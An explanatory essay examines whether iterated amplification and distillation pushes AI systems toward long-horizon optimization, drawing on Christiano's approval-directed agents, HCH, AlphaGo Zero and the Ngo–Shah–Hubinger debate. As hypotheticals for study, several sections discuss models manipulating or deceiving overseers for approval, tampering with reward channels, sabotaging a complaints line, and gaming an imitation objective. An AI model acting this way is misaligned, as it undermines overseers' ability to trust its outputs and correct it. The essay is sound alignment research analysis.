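# Whether iterated amplification and distillation drifts toward long-horizon optimization

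## How amplification, distillation and policy iteration work

Iterated amplification, often called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks that no person can perform or judge unaided. Its main advocate, Paul Christiano, set it out with two colleagues while he worked at OpenAI. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) explains that machine learning needs a training signal, which many important tasks lack. A program can score a game of Go and a person can label a photograph, but a person cannot reliably tell a good plan for a city's transit system from a bad one. Waiting to see how the transit system turns out would take about ten years for each data point. If an AI is instead trained hard on a quick substitute, such as reported user satisfaction, it may learn to manipulate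 users into giving high ratings.

Iterated amplification and distillation alternates two steps. In amplification, a human answers a question with the help of many calls to the current model, and the combination does better than the model alone. In distillation, developers train a fast model to reproduce what the slow combination would say or approve. The new model then replaces the old one, and the cycle repeats.

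Defenders and critics disagree about what happens when the cycle repeats many times. Each training step concerns one judgment, so the method looks short-sighted by design, and its defenders add that every round relies on a human judgment. Critics answer that the loop is structured like policy iteration, the standard method in reinforcement learning for finding behaviour that is optimal over the long run.

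### One round, and then the next

Suppose a city wants to know which of two transit system designs is better. A human, H, must answer with the help of a model, M, which H can call as often as needed. H splits the question into parts, asking one copy of M which design would be more useful to riders, a second which would cost less in total, and a third what could go wrong with each. The copies work separately. H reads the three answers, weighs a lower construction bill against, say, worse service to one district, and writes a verdict. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, calls this combination of a human and a model Amp(M).

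Distillation then trains M to produce H's final answer directly from the question. The training data pair questions with these answers and leave out the subquestions.

Round one also trains M on the smaller questions. For example, H receives "which design would be more useful?" as a separate question and splits it into the routes and groups each design serves well or badly, the likely capacity, and the usual delays and waiting times. When round two begins, a single copy of M can therefore answer the usefulness question roughly as well as H and several copies did together in round one. H combines these better answers into a better verdict on the two designs, and M trains on that verdict. Because M can compare two transit designs in a single call, H can also use that call to help answer a larger question about how a region should divide its money between rail and roads.

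OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes the same process starting from the smallest tasks, with network security as the example. People first demonstrate tiny tasks, such as deciding whether one line in a log file is suspicious. They then take on slightly larger tasks by splitting them into pieces the model has already learned. Eventually they reach tasks like "defend a collection of servers and routers", which a person can split into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the ways the two might interact.

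Christiano and colleagues require only that splitting a question into subquestions help at all. If ten copies of M working together do 10% better than one, M can still learn from their combined answer. The goal is implicit in how H chooses subquestions and weighs the replies, and the weighing includes value judgments. No score from outside the loop defines a good answer.

Describing training as a series of separate rounds is a simplification. In the 2018 implementation, four processes ran at the same time: H answered questions with M's help, a second model learned to predict H's decisions, that model took H's place to produce answers in bulk, and M trained on those answers. M's training targets therefore changed as M improved.

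Christiano and colleagues ran small experiments on five algorithmic puzzles, including finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points and applying a shuffling rule up to 63 times in a row. A hand-written program played the human. M learned the puzzles almost as fast as a model trained directly on the correct answers, and the program had to supply only between 6,000 and 24,000 decompositions per puzzle, while direct training took tens of millions of examples. This is decent evidence that the loop can be stable without an outside score. As the researchers say, it is not evidence about whether people can break up messy real questions. The results also cannot settle anything about long-horizon behaviour, because M took no actions in a changing world.

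### Imitation, approval and HCH

Distillation comes in two main variants, and much of the later argument turns on which one a writer has in mind.

In imitative amplification, M learns to match what the amplified overseer would have written. M's verdict on the transit designs scores higher the more closely it resembles the verdict H would reach with helpers. In approval-based amplification, M writes a verdict, the amplified overseer rates it, and training pushes M toward higher ratings. A verdict that no planner would have thought of can then score very well, either because it is better than anything a planner would write or because it is more persuasive than its quality justifies. The puzzle experiments used imitation, but Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications developers would instead learn a reward function from the amplified system and train the model to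 maximise it, so the approval-based version matters too.

The idealised limit of imitative amplification is called HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". In *Humans consulting HCH*, Christiano imagines a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who consults a further copy, and so on. The copies have to do some of the work, because a question that each one passes along unchanged never gets answered.

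Real training covers only a finite number of the tree's levels. Let M₀ be a model that imitates H alone. M₁ imitates H consulting M₀, which amounts to one human with a layer of human assistants. M₂ imitates H consulting M₁, so the assistants now have assistants. After k rounds, Mₖ approximates a tree with k layers of consultation below the human at the top. If every person asks three subquestions, two rounds approximate a tree of 13 people; with ten subquestions each, five rounds approximate a tree of 111,111. A commenter under the HCH post notes that every level needs its own training process, so the infinite tree can only be approximated. Hubinger adds that exact convergence would also take unlimited data and an unlimited model.

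Approval-based amplification does not in general lead to HCH. Hubinger expands the procedure into a tree in which humans alternate with models. Each model maximises the approval of a human who consults an older model, which in turn maximised the approval of a human with a still older one. An argument that HCH is safe because it contains only people therefore does not apply to this tree. However, the limit is HCH again if the human first works out what they would have said and then rates M's answer by its distance from that. Hubinger also notes that approval is a single-step signal, so it is entirely compatible with a short-sighted agent.

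Depth of consultation is different from planning horizon, which is the number of later steps that influence which action the system chooses now, or which action training reinforces. In the shuffling puzzle, M applies the rule 32 times by working out the effect of 16 applications and using it twice. It gets the 16 from 8, and so on through five levels. The tree is deep, but no future outcome affects M's answer. A single person with no assistants can have a long planning horizon, for example when deciding whether to build a tunnel based on what the city will need in thirty years.

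### Policies, values and policy iteration

The critics' side of the argument borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, where Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) is the standard textbook.

A policy, π, is a rule that picks an action in each situation, or state. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number. The discount factor, γ (gamma), lies between 0 and 1 and fixes how much later rewards count. The value of a state s under the policy π is the discounted total the agent can expect if it starts there and follows π throughout:

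Vπ(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

Here E stands for the average over whatever chance is involved, and R₁, R₂, R₃ are the successive rewards. The Q-function gives the value of taking some particular action a first and following π afterwards:

Qπ(s, a) = E[R₁ + γVπ(S₁)]

where S₁ is the state in which the action lands the agent.

Suppose a transit operator can either skip track maintenance this year, for a reward of 5 now and nothing next year, or do it, for 3 now and 4 next year. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, maintenance is worth 3 + 0.9 × 4 = 6.6 and skipping is worth 5, so maintenance is better. With γ = 0, maintenance is worth only 3, so skipping is better. The two options are equally good at γ = 0.5. Myopic training sets γ = 0, so only the signal for the present step reinforces the present action.

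Policy iteration uses these quantities to turn a poor policy into a good one. It alternates evaluation, which estimates V or Q for the current policy, with improvement, which switches to actions that score better under that estimate. A theorem explains why this works. In the form that *Policy Improvement Theorem (Sutton & Barto)* (2021), a set of notes on the textbook, gives for deterministic policies, it runs: if

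Qπ(s, π′(s)) ≥ Vπ(s) in every state s,

then Vπ′(s) ≥ Vπ(s) in every state s. If the inequality is strict in some state, the new policy π′ is strictly better there.

Suppose that, from every state, using the new policy for one action and then returning to the old one is at least as good as following the old policy throughout. Then using the new policy forever is also at least as good. The proof starts from Vπ(s) ≤ E[R₁ + γVπ(S₁)], where the new policy chooses the first action. The same inequality holds at S₁, so Vπ(S₁) can be replaced by its own one-step bound, and the new policy then chooses the first two actions. Repeating this pushes the old policy's value further into the future, where discounting shrinks its contribution to zero, leaving the value of the new policy. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, alternating between evaluating and improving the policy ends at a policy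 that no single-step change can improve, and that policy is optimal over the whole future. *Notes on finite MDPs, Bellman equations and policy improvement à la Sutton/Barto* (Flemming, 2024) supplies proofs for several results that the textbook leaves unproved.

Policy iteration produces long-range optimality by repeatedly comparing single actions. This works because Vπ already counts the rewards that follow each action. With γ = 0, the Q-function is just the expected immediate reward, and policy iteration settles on the actions that maximize it. To show that amplification is policy iteration in the sense that leads to long-horizon optimization, one therefore has to identify which part of it estimates V, as the critic does in reinforcement learning.

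### AlphaGo Zero as the common reference point

Both sides use AlphaGo Zero to explain their positions. AlphaGo Zero is the DeepMind program that reached superhuman play in Go, starting from random play and using no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the program's training method as a form of policy iteration.

A single neural network takes a board position and outputs p, a probability for each possible move, and v, an estimate of who will win. Before each move it plays, the program runs 1,600 simulations of a tree search. Each simulation works down through possible continuations, favouring moves that have scored well so far and moves that have a high p but have seldom been tried. When it reaches a new position, it uses the network to compute v and averages that number into the score of every move along the path.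 The program then chooses a move according to how often the search visited each one. The search is the improvement step. The fully trained network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning three games in four.

Evaluation comes from self-play. The program plays both sides to the end of the game, and the rules determine the winner, z, written as +1 or −1. Training then adjusts the network on both counts at once, by reducing

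(z − v)² − Σ mₐ log pₐ

plus a small penalty on large weights, where mₐ is the share the search gave to move a. The first term pulls v toward the actual result. The second pulls p toward the search's choice, so that next time the network proposes at a glance what the search took 1,600 simulations to find. The stronger network makes the next search stronger.

Silver and colleagues also published games from different stages of training, which show the horizon lengthening. After three hours, the program captured stones greedily, like a human beginner. By 19 hours, it handled influence and territory, whose benefits come only much later in a game. This is unsurprising, since training used the final result of each game from the start.

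The general method is called expert iteration. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017), a slow expert, usually a tree search, finds better moves and a fast apprentice network learns to imitate them. Progress depends on how much better the expert is than the apprentice and how closely the apprentice learns to match it. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classes the method as approximate policy iteration, except that each improvement looks several moves ahead instead of one as in the textbook form.

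*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) likens AlphaGo Zero to amplification, with the move probabilities corresponding to the weak model and the tree search to the amplified system. Christiano describes the loop as converging to a fixed point of a "policy-improvement-operator", and he hopes to replace tree search with an operator that keeps the system aligned with human wishes as it makes the system smarter.

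Christiano's post makes a small error in describing the amplification scheme as tree search "+ using a rollout to see who wins". In computer Go, a rollout is a fast game that a program plays out from some position to guess the winner. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used rollouts in their search, but Silver and colleagues state that AlphaGo Zero's search performs none, and the announcement by Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, lists their absence among the program's new features. The closest equivalents in AlphaGo Zero are simulations that happen to reach the end of a game, which are scored by the rules, and self-play games, which each produce a winner. Christiano may have meant the self-play games, but those are part of evaluation, not the search. The error does little harm to his analogy, but it obscures how information about winning reaches the search, which is mostly through the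 training of v, which the next search then uses.

| Role in the loop | AlphaGo Zero | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Fast policy | Move probabilities p | Model M |
| Improvement | Tree search guided by p and v | Human H with copies of M |
| What the fast policy learns from | The search's move choices | H's answers, or H's ratings |
| Estimate of long-run value | v, trained on who won | No separate component |
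| Check from outside the loop | The rules of Go | None |

The disagreement is about the last two rows. Christiano and colleagues say the key difference between their method and expert iteration is that theirs has no external objective. In the comments under *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, one reader points out that a game of Go has a winner even when both players move at random, which gives AlphaGo Zero a signal that the amplified human never gets. Another participant agrees that this makes AlphaGo Zero "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable. The same gap looks reassuring when the concern is long-horizon optimization, because iterated amplification has no obvious counterpart to the component that made AlphaGo Zero's training depend on distant outcomes.

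Policy iteration can still happen through the questions and answers, even with no reward in the training code. In the shortest-path puzzle of 2018, the stand-in for the human finds the distance from a point to a destination by taking the model's current choice of next point, asking for the distance from there, and adding one. To pick a next point, it compares the model's current choice with an alternative and keeps whichever is nearer the destination. The distance answers are a value function for the model's current way of finding routes, and the comparison is an improvement step. In this puzzle the question asks for the best route, so the user has requested long-horizon optimization. It is much harder to say whether human overseers bring in something similar when they rate single actions.

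### Three things "drift" can mean

The answer to whether the loop drifts toward long-horizon optimization can differ for the training signal, the model's behaviour, and the model's reasoning.

The training signal is long-horizon if later steps affect which action training reinforces now. Within one round of myopic training, the algorithm does not add up future rewards. The overseer's rating can still include a forecast, as when a planner gives skipped maintenance a low rating because it will lead to breakdowns next year. Across rounds, training might also favour actions as if it were using an estimate of long-run value, even if no component explicitly contains one. Such an estimate is called an implicit critic, and calculation can partly settle whether one arises.

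A finished system's behaviour is long-horizon if, over a sequence of actions, it gives up something now for more later, as a policy chosen for its long-run value would. One can test this without knowing how the system was trained or how it works inside. AlphaGo Zero's network behaves this way even with the search switched off. It picks each move in a single pass, but its moves still serve the final outcome of the game because it was trained to reproduce the results of many searches.

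Reasoning is the hardest of these to observe. Hubinger calls a model myopic if it chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH's answer, and non-myopic if it chooses its output for the consequences of giving it. A myopic model can still reason about the future. One that imitates a transit planner has to forecast decades of ridership, because forecasts are part of a planner's answer. It would be non-myopic only if it also chose its answer for the effects that answer would have. Two models could give the same recommendation, one because a planner would give it and the other because of the expected effects of giving it. The tree of subquestions does not help distinguish them, since Christiano and colleagues expect the procedure the model learns to differ, in general, from the one that produced its training data.

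## The view that the loop stays anchored to human judgment

Christiano's defence of amplification began before amplification itself, with his December 2014 proposal for an approval-directed agent. In his example, a human named Hugh oversees an AI named Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent instead takes the action it expects to lead to the best outcome.

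In chess, an approval-directed Arthur plays the move Hugh would think best, rather than the move most likely to win, as a goal-directed Arthur would, so it can't play better than Hugh can judge. Christiano accepted that limit. In return, Arthur does not carry out a plan it expects Hugh to reject on inspection, however well the plan would work.

He thought this was a good trade for several reasons. An overseer who judges outcomes has to be able to evaluate the whole future, while one who judges single actions can start out simple and improve alongside the agent. An agent with a wrongly written goal may never correct it, but an approval-directed agent will change its own design, or even its overseer, if Hugh approves. Mistakes should also do less harm. If Hugh is apathetic and rates carelessly, Arthur becomes a careless worker rather than energetically pursuing a distorted version of Hugh's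 values. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* adds the example of an agent considering whether to take the user's brain apart to learn what the user wants. An agent would need very little intelligence to predict that the user would disapprove.

Hugh's ratings take the future into account, since Christiano advised him to rate one action above another if he expects it to have better consequences. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead gives waiting 0.995 when the bridge is sound, because waiting does so little harm, waiting has an expected rating of about 0.995, so Arthur waits. The defenders are therefore making the fairly narrow claim that a distant consequence can influence Arthur's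 choice, but only through Hugh's opinion of it.

This can fail because a wide enough search over possible actions will find one whose description alone persuades Hugh to approve it. Defenders answer that Hugh should be smarter than whatever process proposes the actions. Amplification is supposed to make him smarter by giving him copies of Arthur as assistants.

### What the improvement step preserves

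The defenders' account of repetition starts from Christiano's description of the loop as converging to a fixed point. Write A for the current policy and F for the improvement step, whether that is tree search or a human with copies of the model. If training settles, it settles at a policy A* for which

F(A*) = A*

so that F can improve it no further. Nothing in this equation says what the policy is trying to do or how far ahead it plans. If F keeps some property whenever A has it, and the imitation is exact, then every later policy has the property too. If F damages the property a little, repetition can damage it a lot. On this view, the thing to examine is F.

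In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano rules out tree search toward a simple goal in the real world because it would not preserve alignment. One commenter argues that such a search maximizes a utility function a computer can calculate, and that strong enough optimization of an imperfect function departs from what people want. For example, a search over transit plans scored by reported delays would favour plans that make delays hard to report. Christiano suggests that letting a policy "think longer" might do better. A planner given a week instead of an afternoon to consider a proposal presumably cares about the same riders and gives better advice. But he says the starting policy must already be close enough to aligned that it "wants" to be aligned, in some sense.

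One of Christiano's main worries in 2014 was that very long reflection might change the overseer's priorities, for example by making him care less about the real world. He thought a few hours at a desk were close enough to ordinary life to be safe, and he expected gradual changes to be easier to predict than a single large one. Each round of amplification is a gradual change of this sort, but many small changes can add up to a large one. Going gradually gives people more chances to notice a problem, but it doesn't limit how large the problem can become.

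Distillation also causes trouble, because the new model imitates the amplified system imperfectly. Ofer, in a comment on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, considers a safe distillation step the hardest part of the proposal. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, uses Go to work out how much imperfection the loop can tolerate. He calls a Go program aligned if it is trying to win, and capable if it is good at steering the game toward whatever it is trying to achieve. Tree search improves AlphaGo Zero on both counts. Retraining the network makes the program slightly worse on both, since the network only approximates the search. The program still improves because the search adds more than the retraining loses.

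A simple model shows what this requires of amplification. Let eₙ be the size of some misalignment after n rounds. Suppose each amplification step multiplies it by c and each distillation adds ε:

eₙ₊₁ = c·eₙ + ε

With c = 0.5 and ε = 2, the misalignment levels off at 4 however long the loop runs. With c = 1, where the overseer neither corrects old errors nor makes them worse, it reaches 100 after 50 rounds. With c above 1, it grows exponentially. Distillation therefore doesn't have to be perfect if the overseer reliably corrects part of each error it inherits. Christiano has a separate reason to expect such correction, which is that a corrigible system would help its overseers find its mistakes. He was more hopeful than confident, and in a 2017 post that Ofer quotes, he put the chance that the basic strategy could eventually train benign, state-of-the-art agents at "perhaps as high as 50%".

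### The missing reward function and the 2018 experiments

A flaw in a fixed reward function persists throughout training, and a more capable agent exploits more of it. The loop that Christiano and colleagues built has no fixed formula to exploit, because the overseer works out again in each round what a good answer is. The loop also has no later reward that gives credit to earlier answers, which matters for the question of drift.

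In 2018 it was still unclear whether such a loop could learn anything reliably, so the researchers tried it on their five puzzles. The program that stood in for the human could ask M subquestions and look up certain raw facts about the puzzle.

| Puzzle | How the program split a question | Facts it could look up |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a shuffling rule many times | Apply it half as many times, twice over | Where the rule sends one item |
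| Find a variable's value in a chain of definitions | Find the two variables in its definition, then combine them | Each definition, and the result of combining two values |
| Add up a function over all strings that fit a pattern | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two totals | The function's value for one complete string |
| Find the label that a group of connected points shares | Find a point nearer the labelled one and ask for its label | A random neighbour, whether two points connect, any label on a point |
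| Find the shortest path between two points | Choose a next point, ask for the distance from there, and add one | A random neighbour, whether a link exists |

M was a Transformer, the kind of neural network used in today's language models. It started with puzzles of size 8 and moved to larger ones, up to size 64, whenever it could predict at least 85% of its training answers. When the subanswers contradicted each other or didn't determine an answer, the program answered with a question mark.

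Amplification needed about twice as much computation per question as training on the correct answers. In the shuffling puzzle, the researchers tracked accuracy at each depth of the tree. M was always somewhat less accurate than the program working with copies of M, as one would expect of an imitator. The program with copies of M was in turn slightly less accurate at each depth than M was one level down, because a correct answer needed several correct subanswers. Errors therefore accumulated up the tree, but not fast enough to stop M from learning. The researchers also answered subquestions with an average of recent versions of M, after early tests suggested that this made training more stable.

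The loop was stable on these puzzles, but they are a poor test of drift because each has one right answer. In the shuffling puzzle, the program can look up the effect of one application, and that determines the effect of any larger number. If M gets the effect of four applications wrong, its answer will keep differing from the combined system's answer, which is built from correct answers for two, until training corrects M. The program also can't get tired, change its mind about what counts as a good answer, or find a wrong answer persuasive. To test for drift, researchers would need questions, such as a choice between two transit plans, on which several answers could satisfy the overseer and some are more far-sighted than others. They would then need to see which kind the loop came to favour.

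### An overseer who never reads the model's answer

For imitative amplification, Evan Hubinger gave a more specific reason to think that the loop won't reward manipulation. He made the argument in an online debate with Rohin Shah, who defended myopic training, and Richard Ngo, who criticised it.

Suppose the city asks whether to expand its buses or its railway. H consults copies of M and writes an answer in favour of buses. Separately, M writes an answer in favour of rail that is so well argued that it would have changed H's mind, but H never reads it. A program measures a large distance between the two texts, and training pushes M toward recommending buses. Training doesn't reward M for being persuasive. H may think hard about the long-term effects of H's own recommendation, but H never judges M's answer by the effects it would have.

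Approval-based amplification lacks this protection because H reads and rates M's answer. Hubinger warns that this gives M a direct incentive to fool H.

Ngo argued that the supervisor of a myopically trained agent must predict what the agent will do next, and can be manipulated while doing so. He called Hubinger's exception reasonable, though he doubts that imitative amplification will be competitive with other methods.

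Hubinger extends the argument to the idealised limit, HCH. Because HCH consists entirely of people, and developers can choose those people and tell them how to work, he argues that it should be possible to ensure that all the optimization comes from them. Developers would have to guard against "memetic selection", in which ideas spread through the tree because they are good at spreading. He adds that the safety of HCH depends heavily on who the people are and what policy they follow. Imitation can keep M from becoming more far-sighted than its overseer, but it doesn't limit how far-sighted the overseer is. If HCH draws up thirty-year plans, a perfect imitator draws up the same plans.

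M's answers can still influence what H writes, because H reads answers from copies of M while working on larger questions. Hubinger notes in passing that a non-myopic M might therefore make its answers simpler and less useful, so that H becomes easier to predict. Training doesn't encourage this, since it scores each answer separately and a needlessly simple answer would be further from H's. But a model that cared about its total error across all questions might do it anyway. Hubinger's argument is thus quite strong as a claim about the training signal, but it applies to the model's reasoning only if M treats each question separately.

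### Stronger overseers and smaller errors

Shah's defence covers approval as well as imitation. He starts from the premise that the overseer can be stronger than the agent it trains. With amplification, M may become far more capable than any unaided human but remain less capable than its overseer, so a more capable overseer checks its work at every stage. The 2018 shuffling puzzle is consistent with this, since M remained less capable than the combined system throughout.

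This ordering is not guaranteed in a realistic system. Hubinger notes that M could overtake the systems it learned from if it found a much more compact way to do what they do, and he thinks competitive training requires such compression. Even a stronger overseer could miss deception if hiding it is easier than finding it. Shah concedes that if the agent is more capable than the overseer, developers are relying on training to generalise in the right way. He would not expect myopic training to be much better at that than ordinary reinforcement learning, if it is better at all.

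He puts more weight on the claim that a small error in a reward function can create an incentive for catastrophe, while a small error in approval probably won't. Most simple rewards make it useful to gain resources or avoid being switched off, because those steps help with almost any goal. Approval encourages such steps only if the overseer thinks they are right. In Shah's example, an agent trained on the score in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points, which a human watching would not have approved of. He grants that a human handing out rewards would probably have stopped it too, and says that people are better at giving approval than at giving rewards.

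The difference between the two kinds of error is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a programming mistake gives a transit agent 1 extra point for every day on which the complaints line is out of order, and the agent could put the line out of order for good ten days from now. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the extra points are worth

γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + γ¹² + … = 0.99¹⁰ / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 90

at the start. Reinforcement learning would favour sabotaging the line if doing so cost anything less than 90 points. Now suppose the agent learns from approval with γ = 0, and the overseer adds 1 point to every rating given while the line is down. All the actions available on such a day get the same bonus, so the choice among them doesn't change. The actions that led to the sabotage get no credit for it at all. For the agent to learn sabotage, the overseer would have to overrate the individual steps toward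 it.

That supports Shah as long as the overseer's mistakes are unrelated to each other. If the overseer rates every action by how much it contributes to some future result, and overvalues that result, it will rate every step toward it too highly. Another participant in the debate similarly argued that HCH could tolerate independent errors on different questions, but not a wrong conclusion about human values that spread through the tree. Ngo goes further and argues that any approval signal is equivalent to some reward signal.

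Shah has continued to work on this idea. He co-wrote the paper on MONA, a method that combines myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Filan (2025) interviews his co-author David Lindner of Google DeepMind about the method.

### Nobody wins at the end

The grounding objection challenges the whole defence. It holds that amplification, unlike a game of Go, never produces a winner. Charlie Steiner raised it in 2019 in the comments under *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. He acknowledged that he had at first misunderstood the tree in amplification, but he kept a narrower form of the objection.

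The commenter Gurkenglas replied that amplification is also grounded, because the consultation eventually reaches a human who has no model to consult. Steiner accepted this for the training data, but not for the amplification step. Christiano granted that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded and said this partly motivated the 2018 experiments.

Gurkenglas is right about the puzzles. The program at the bottom of the tree could look up facts, and every answer above rested on them. The person at the bottom of a tree about transit policy has some facts and many opinions. That tree is anchored to human judgment, as the defenders say, but people's judgment of a policy can differ from how the policy turns out.

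How much this matters depends on whether the process corrects its mistakes. AlexMennen gives an example from Go. If AlphaGo Zero overvalues a bad position, it searches for ways to reach that position, which is the behaviour people worry about in a powerful optimizer. But the same search also reveals bias in the program's predictions for the positions that follow, and this helps the program correct the original value.

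Amplification has neither this kind of search nor this kind of correction. Suppose planners tend to overestimate how many people will ride a new railway line. M learns this bias from them. In the next round, H consults several copies of M that share the bias and takes their agreement as confirmation. Nobody in the loop sees the low ridership ten years later. H may notice the bias by thinking harder or by looking up figures for older lines, but nothing forces H to do so. In the simple model above, c is less than 1 only if H does this sort of thing reliably. Hubinger has a similar worry about approval, that the method may look better than it is if people take a long time to discover that convincing ideas are bad.

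The human's part in the loop may also be smaller than the word "anchored" suggests. In the 2018 experiments, M's training answers came from a model that predicted H's decisions and worked with copies of M, rather than directly from H. Hubinger likewise expects M to take the human's place some of the time. Such shortcuts may be unavoidable because human time is expensive, but they mean that much of M's training signal comes from a prediction of human judgment, and somebody also has to catch the errors in that prediction.

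Amplification has no equivalent of the final game result that taught AlphaGo Zero to value influence and territory over quick captures and kept its mistakes from lasting. An uncorrected error could make the system more far-sighted, less far-sighted, or just worse at transit planning, so poor grounding alone is no reason to expect drift toward long horizons. Critics have to show that repeated human judgment pushes the system in that direction.

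## The view that the overseer acts as a critic and the loop as policy iteration

The push toward long-horizon optimization could come from the overseer's own forecasts. Richard Ngo argued roughly this in 2020, in the critique of myopic training that opened his debate with Shah and Hubinger. If an overseer rates actions one at a time and wants the agent to do well at tasks that take many steps, the ratings have to include an estimate of where each action leads in the long run. In reinforcement learning, the critic makes that estimate, so on Ngo's account myopic training still has a critic in the form of the human overseer.

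### What a competent agent needs from its overseer

With γ = 0, the signal for today's action must already include the action's value for outcomes many steps later, or the agent learns nothing useful. Ngo allows at first that the signal might depend on the next state, s′, as well as on the present state s and the action a. But an overseer who has to look a long way ahead anyway gains little from seeing one step of it, so he drops s′ and writes the approval as M(s, a). (This M is a set of ratings, not the model M from the earlier examples.)

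He counts the agent's thoughts during a step as part of its action, so the overseer can rate them too. His argument concerns agents that act in the world, and he concedes that it applies less to systems that only propose high-level ideas, such as scientific theories. It doesn't cover the 2018 puzzle solver, but it clearly covers a system that runs a transit line day by day.

A programmer can write down the rule for who wins a game of Go, but to rate each move, as the overseer must, the programmer would have to know what the move is for. Ngo thinks this requirement would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades. He says that, in general, the overseer must be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps much more.

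Amplification is supposed to supply such an overseer, and Ngo calls it an important research direction. But he doesn't see why the amplified overseer should give approvals to a myopic agent instead of rewards to a far-sighted one. When Shah pointed out that the overseer in amplification is more capable than the agent, Ngo replied that he had mainly been considering that case too. However capable the overseer is, it still has to rate this year's track maintenance by its effect on next year's trains. Shah doubts that people always rate actions by forecasting their results, and much of the dispute is about this.

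An overseer who forecasts has to assume something about what the agent will do after the action being rated. If the overseer assumes that the agent will carry on as it does now, the approval ratings estimate Qπ, the Q-function of the current policy. Training toward the higher-rated actions is then the improvement step of policy iteration, and the overseer evaluates the improved agent in the next round. If the overseer instead assumes the best possible continuation, the ratings estimate Q*, the Q-function of an optimal policy, and perfect training on them would reach that policy in a single round. Ngo's formal argument uses Q*.

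### Turning approvals into rewards

For a given reward function R, the optimal Q-function satisfies

Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)]

so the value of an action is its reward now plus the discounted value of the best action available next. An agent that simply takes the action with the highest Q* in each state behaves optimally over the long run. Training with γ = 0 on Q* therefore aims at the same policy as ordinary training on R.

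Ngo also works in the other direction. Take any approval function M, however the overseer arrived at it, put it where Q* stands, and solve for the reward:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max over a′ of M(s′, a′)

With this reward, R(s, a, s′) + γ max M(s′, a′) equals M(s, a) whatever the next state is, so M satisfies the equation for Q*. As long as γ is below 1 and the ratings are bounded, only one function satisfies that equation, so M is the optimal Q-function of R.

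Suppose a transit line has either sound or worn track. Each year the operator can look after the track or not, and the overseer rates the four possibilities. The best rating is 8 on sound track and 5 on worn track. With γ = 0.9, the formula gives these rewards:

| State and action | Approval M | Next state | Equivalent reward R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound track, maintain | 8 | Sound | 8 − 0.9 × 8 = 0.8 |
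| Sound track, skip maintenance | 6 | Worn | 6 − 0.9 × 5 = 1.5 |
| Worn track, repair | 5 | Sound | 5 − 0.9 × 8 = −2.2 |
| Worn track, keep running | 2 | Worn | 2 − 0.9 × 5 = −2.5 |

The myopic agent compares the overseer's ratings, 8 for maintaining the track and 6 for skipping, and maintains it. For the agent trained on R, skipping gives a higher R this year, 1.5 against 0.8. But maintaining every year is worth 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8, while skipping once, repairing, and maintaining from then on is worth 1.5 − 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.81 × 8 = 6. These values match the overseer's original ratings, so both agents end up with the same policy.

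The two agents learn it differently. Shah argues that an overseer who gives approvals has already done the credit assignment, tracing later results back to the actions responsible for them. Converting the approvals to rewards discards that work, so the agent has to repeat it. In the table, an agent that starts with no estimate of the future prefers to skip maintenance until it learns how worn track affects later results, whereas the myopic agent can identify the right choice from the first ratings.

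Ngo agrees, and expects that the myopic version would learn better if developers turned HCH's approvals into rewards with his formula and changed nothing else. He thinks rewards would work better only if HCH also noticed its earlier misjudgments and added rewards to correct them. The formula is also hard to apply when there are too many actions to check, though Ngo expects that a reward very close to the equivalent one would usually be available.

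The equivalence also assumes that the agent cannot influence the training setup. Ngo concedes that the two kinds of training can diverge sharply if it can. An agent that cares about later rewards will try to reach steps where it can inflate the signal, while a myopic agent only learns that tampering is good in the states where it is possible. He doubts that this matters much in practice, because an agent is very unlikely to discover by chance how to alter its training code. An agent that tampers probably already wanted to, so the developers' real problem is to stop it from wanting to.

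That same year Ngo co-authored a paper that took the incentive to tamper more seriously. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) considered agents that can influence every channel of feedback. They combined approval with a procedure that decouples the collection of feedback from the agent's behaviour, and proved that the combination has the right incentives for a natural class of corruptions. So approval can be useful where the equivalence fails, although in this method it does not prevent tampering by itself.

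### The same formula applied to random ratings

Alex Turner, who studies when optimal policies seek power, objected that the equivalence isn't enough to show that an agent will seek power. If M assigns each action a fixed random number between 0 and 1, an agent that always takes the action with the highest number is optimal for some reward function, by Ngo's formula, but it plainly doesn't seek power.

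For instance, suppose the ratings are drawn at random, without any forecasting, and come out as 0.3 for maintaining sound track, 0.7 for skipping maintenance, 0.1 for repairing worn track and 0.9 for continuing to run on it. The agent lets the track wear out and never repairs it. With γ = 0.9, the formula makes this the optimal long-term plan for a reward that is 0.09 for each year of running on worn track and negative for everything else.

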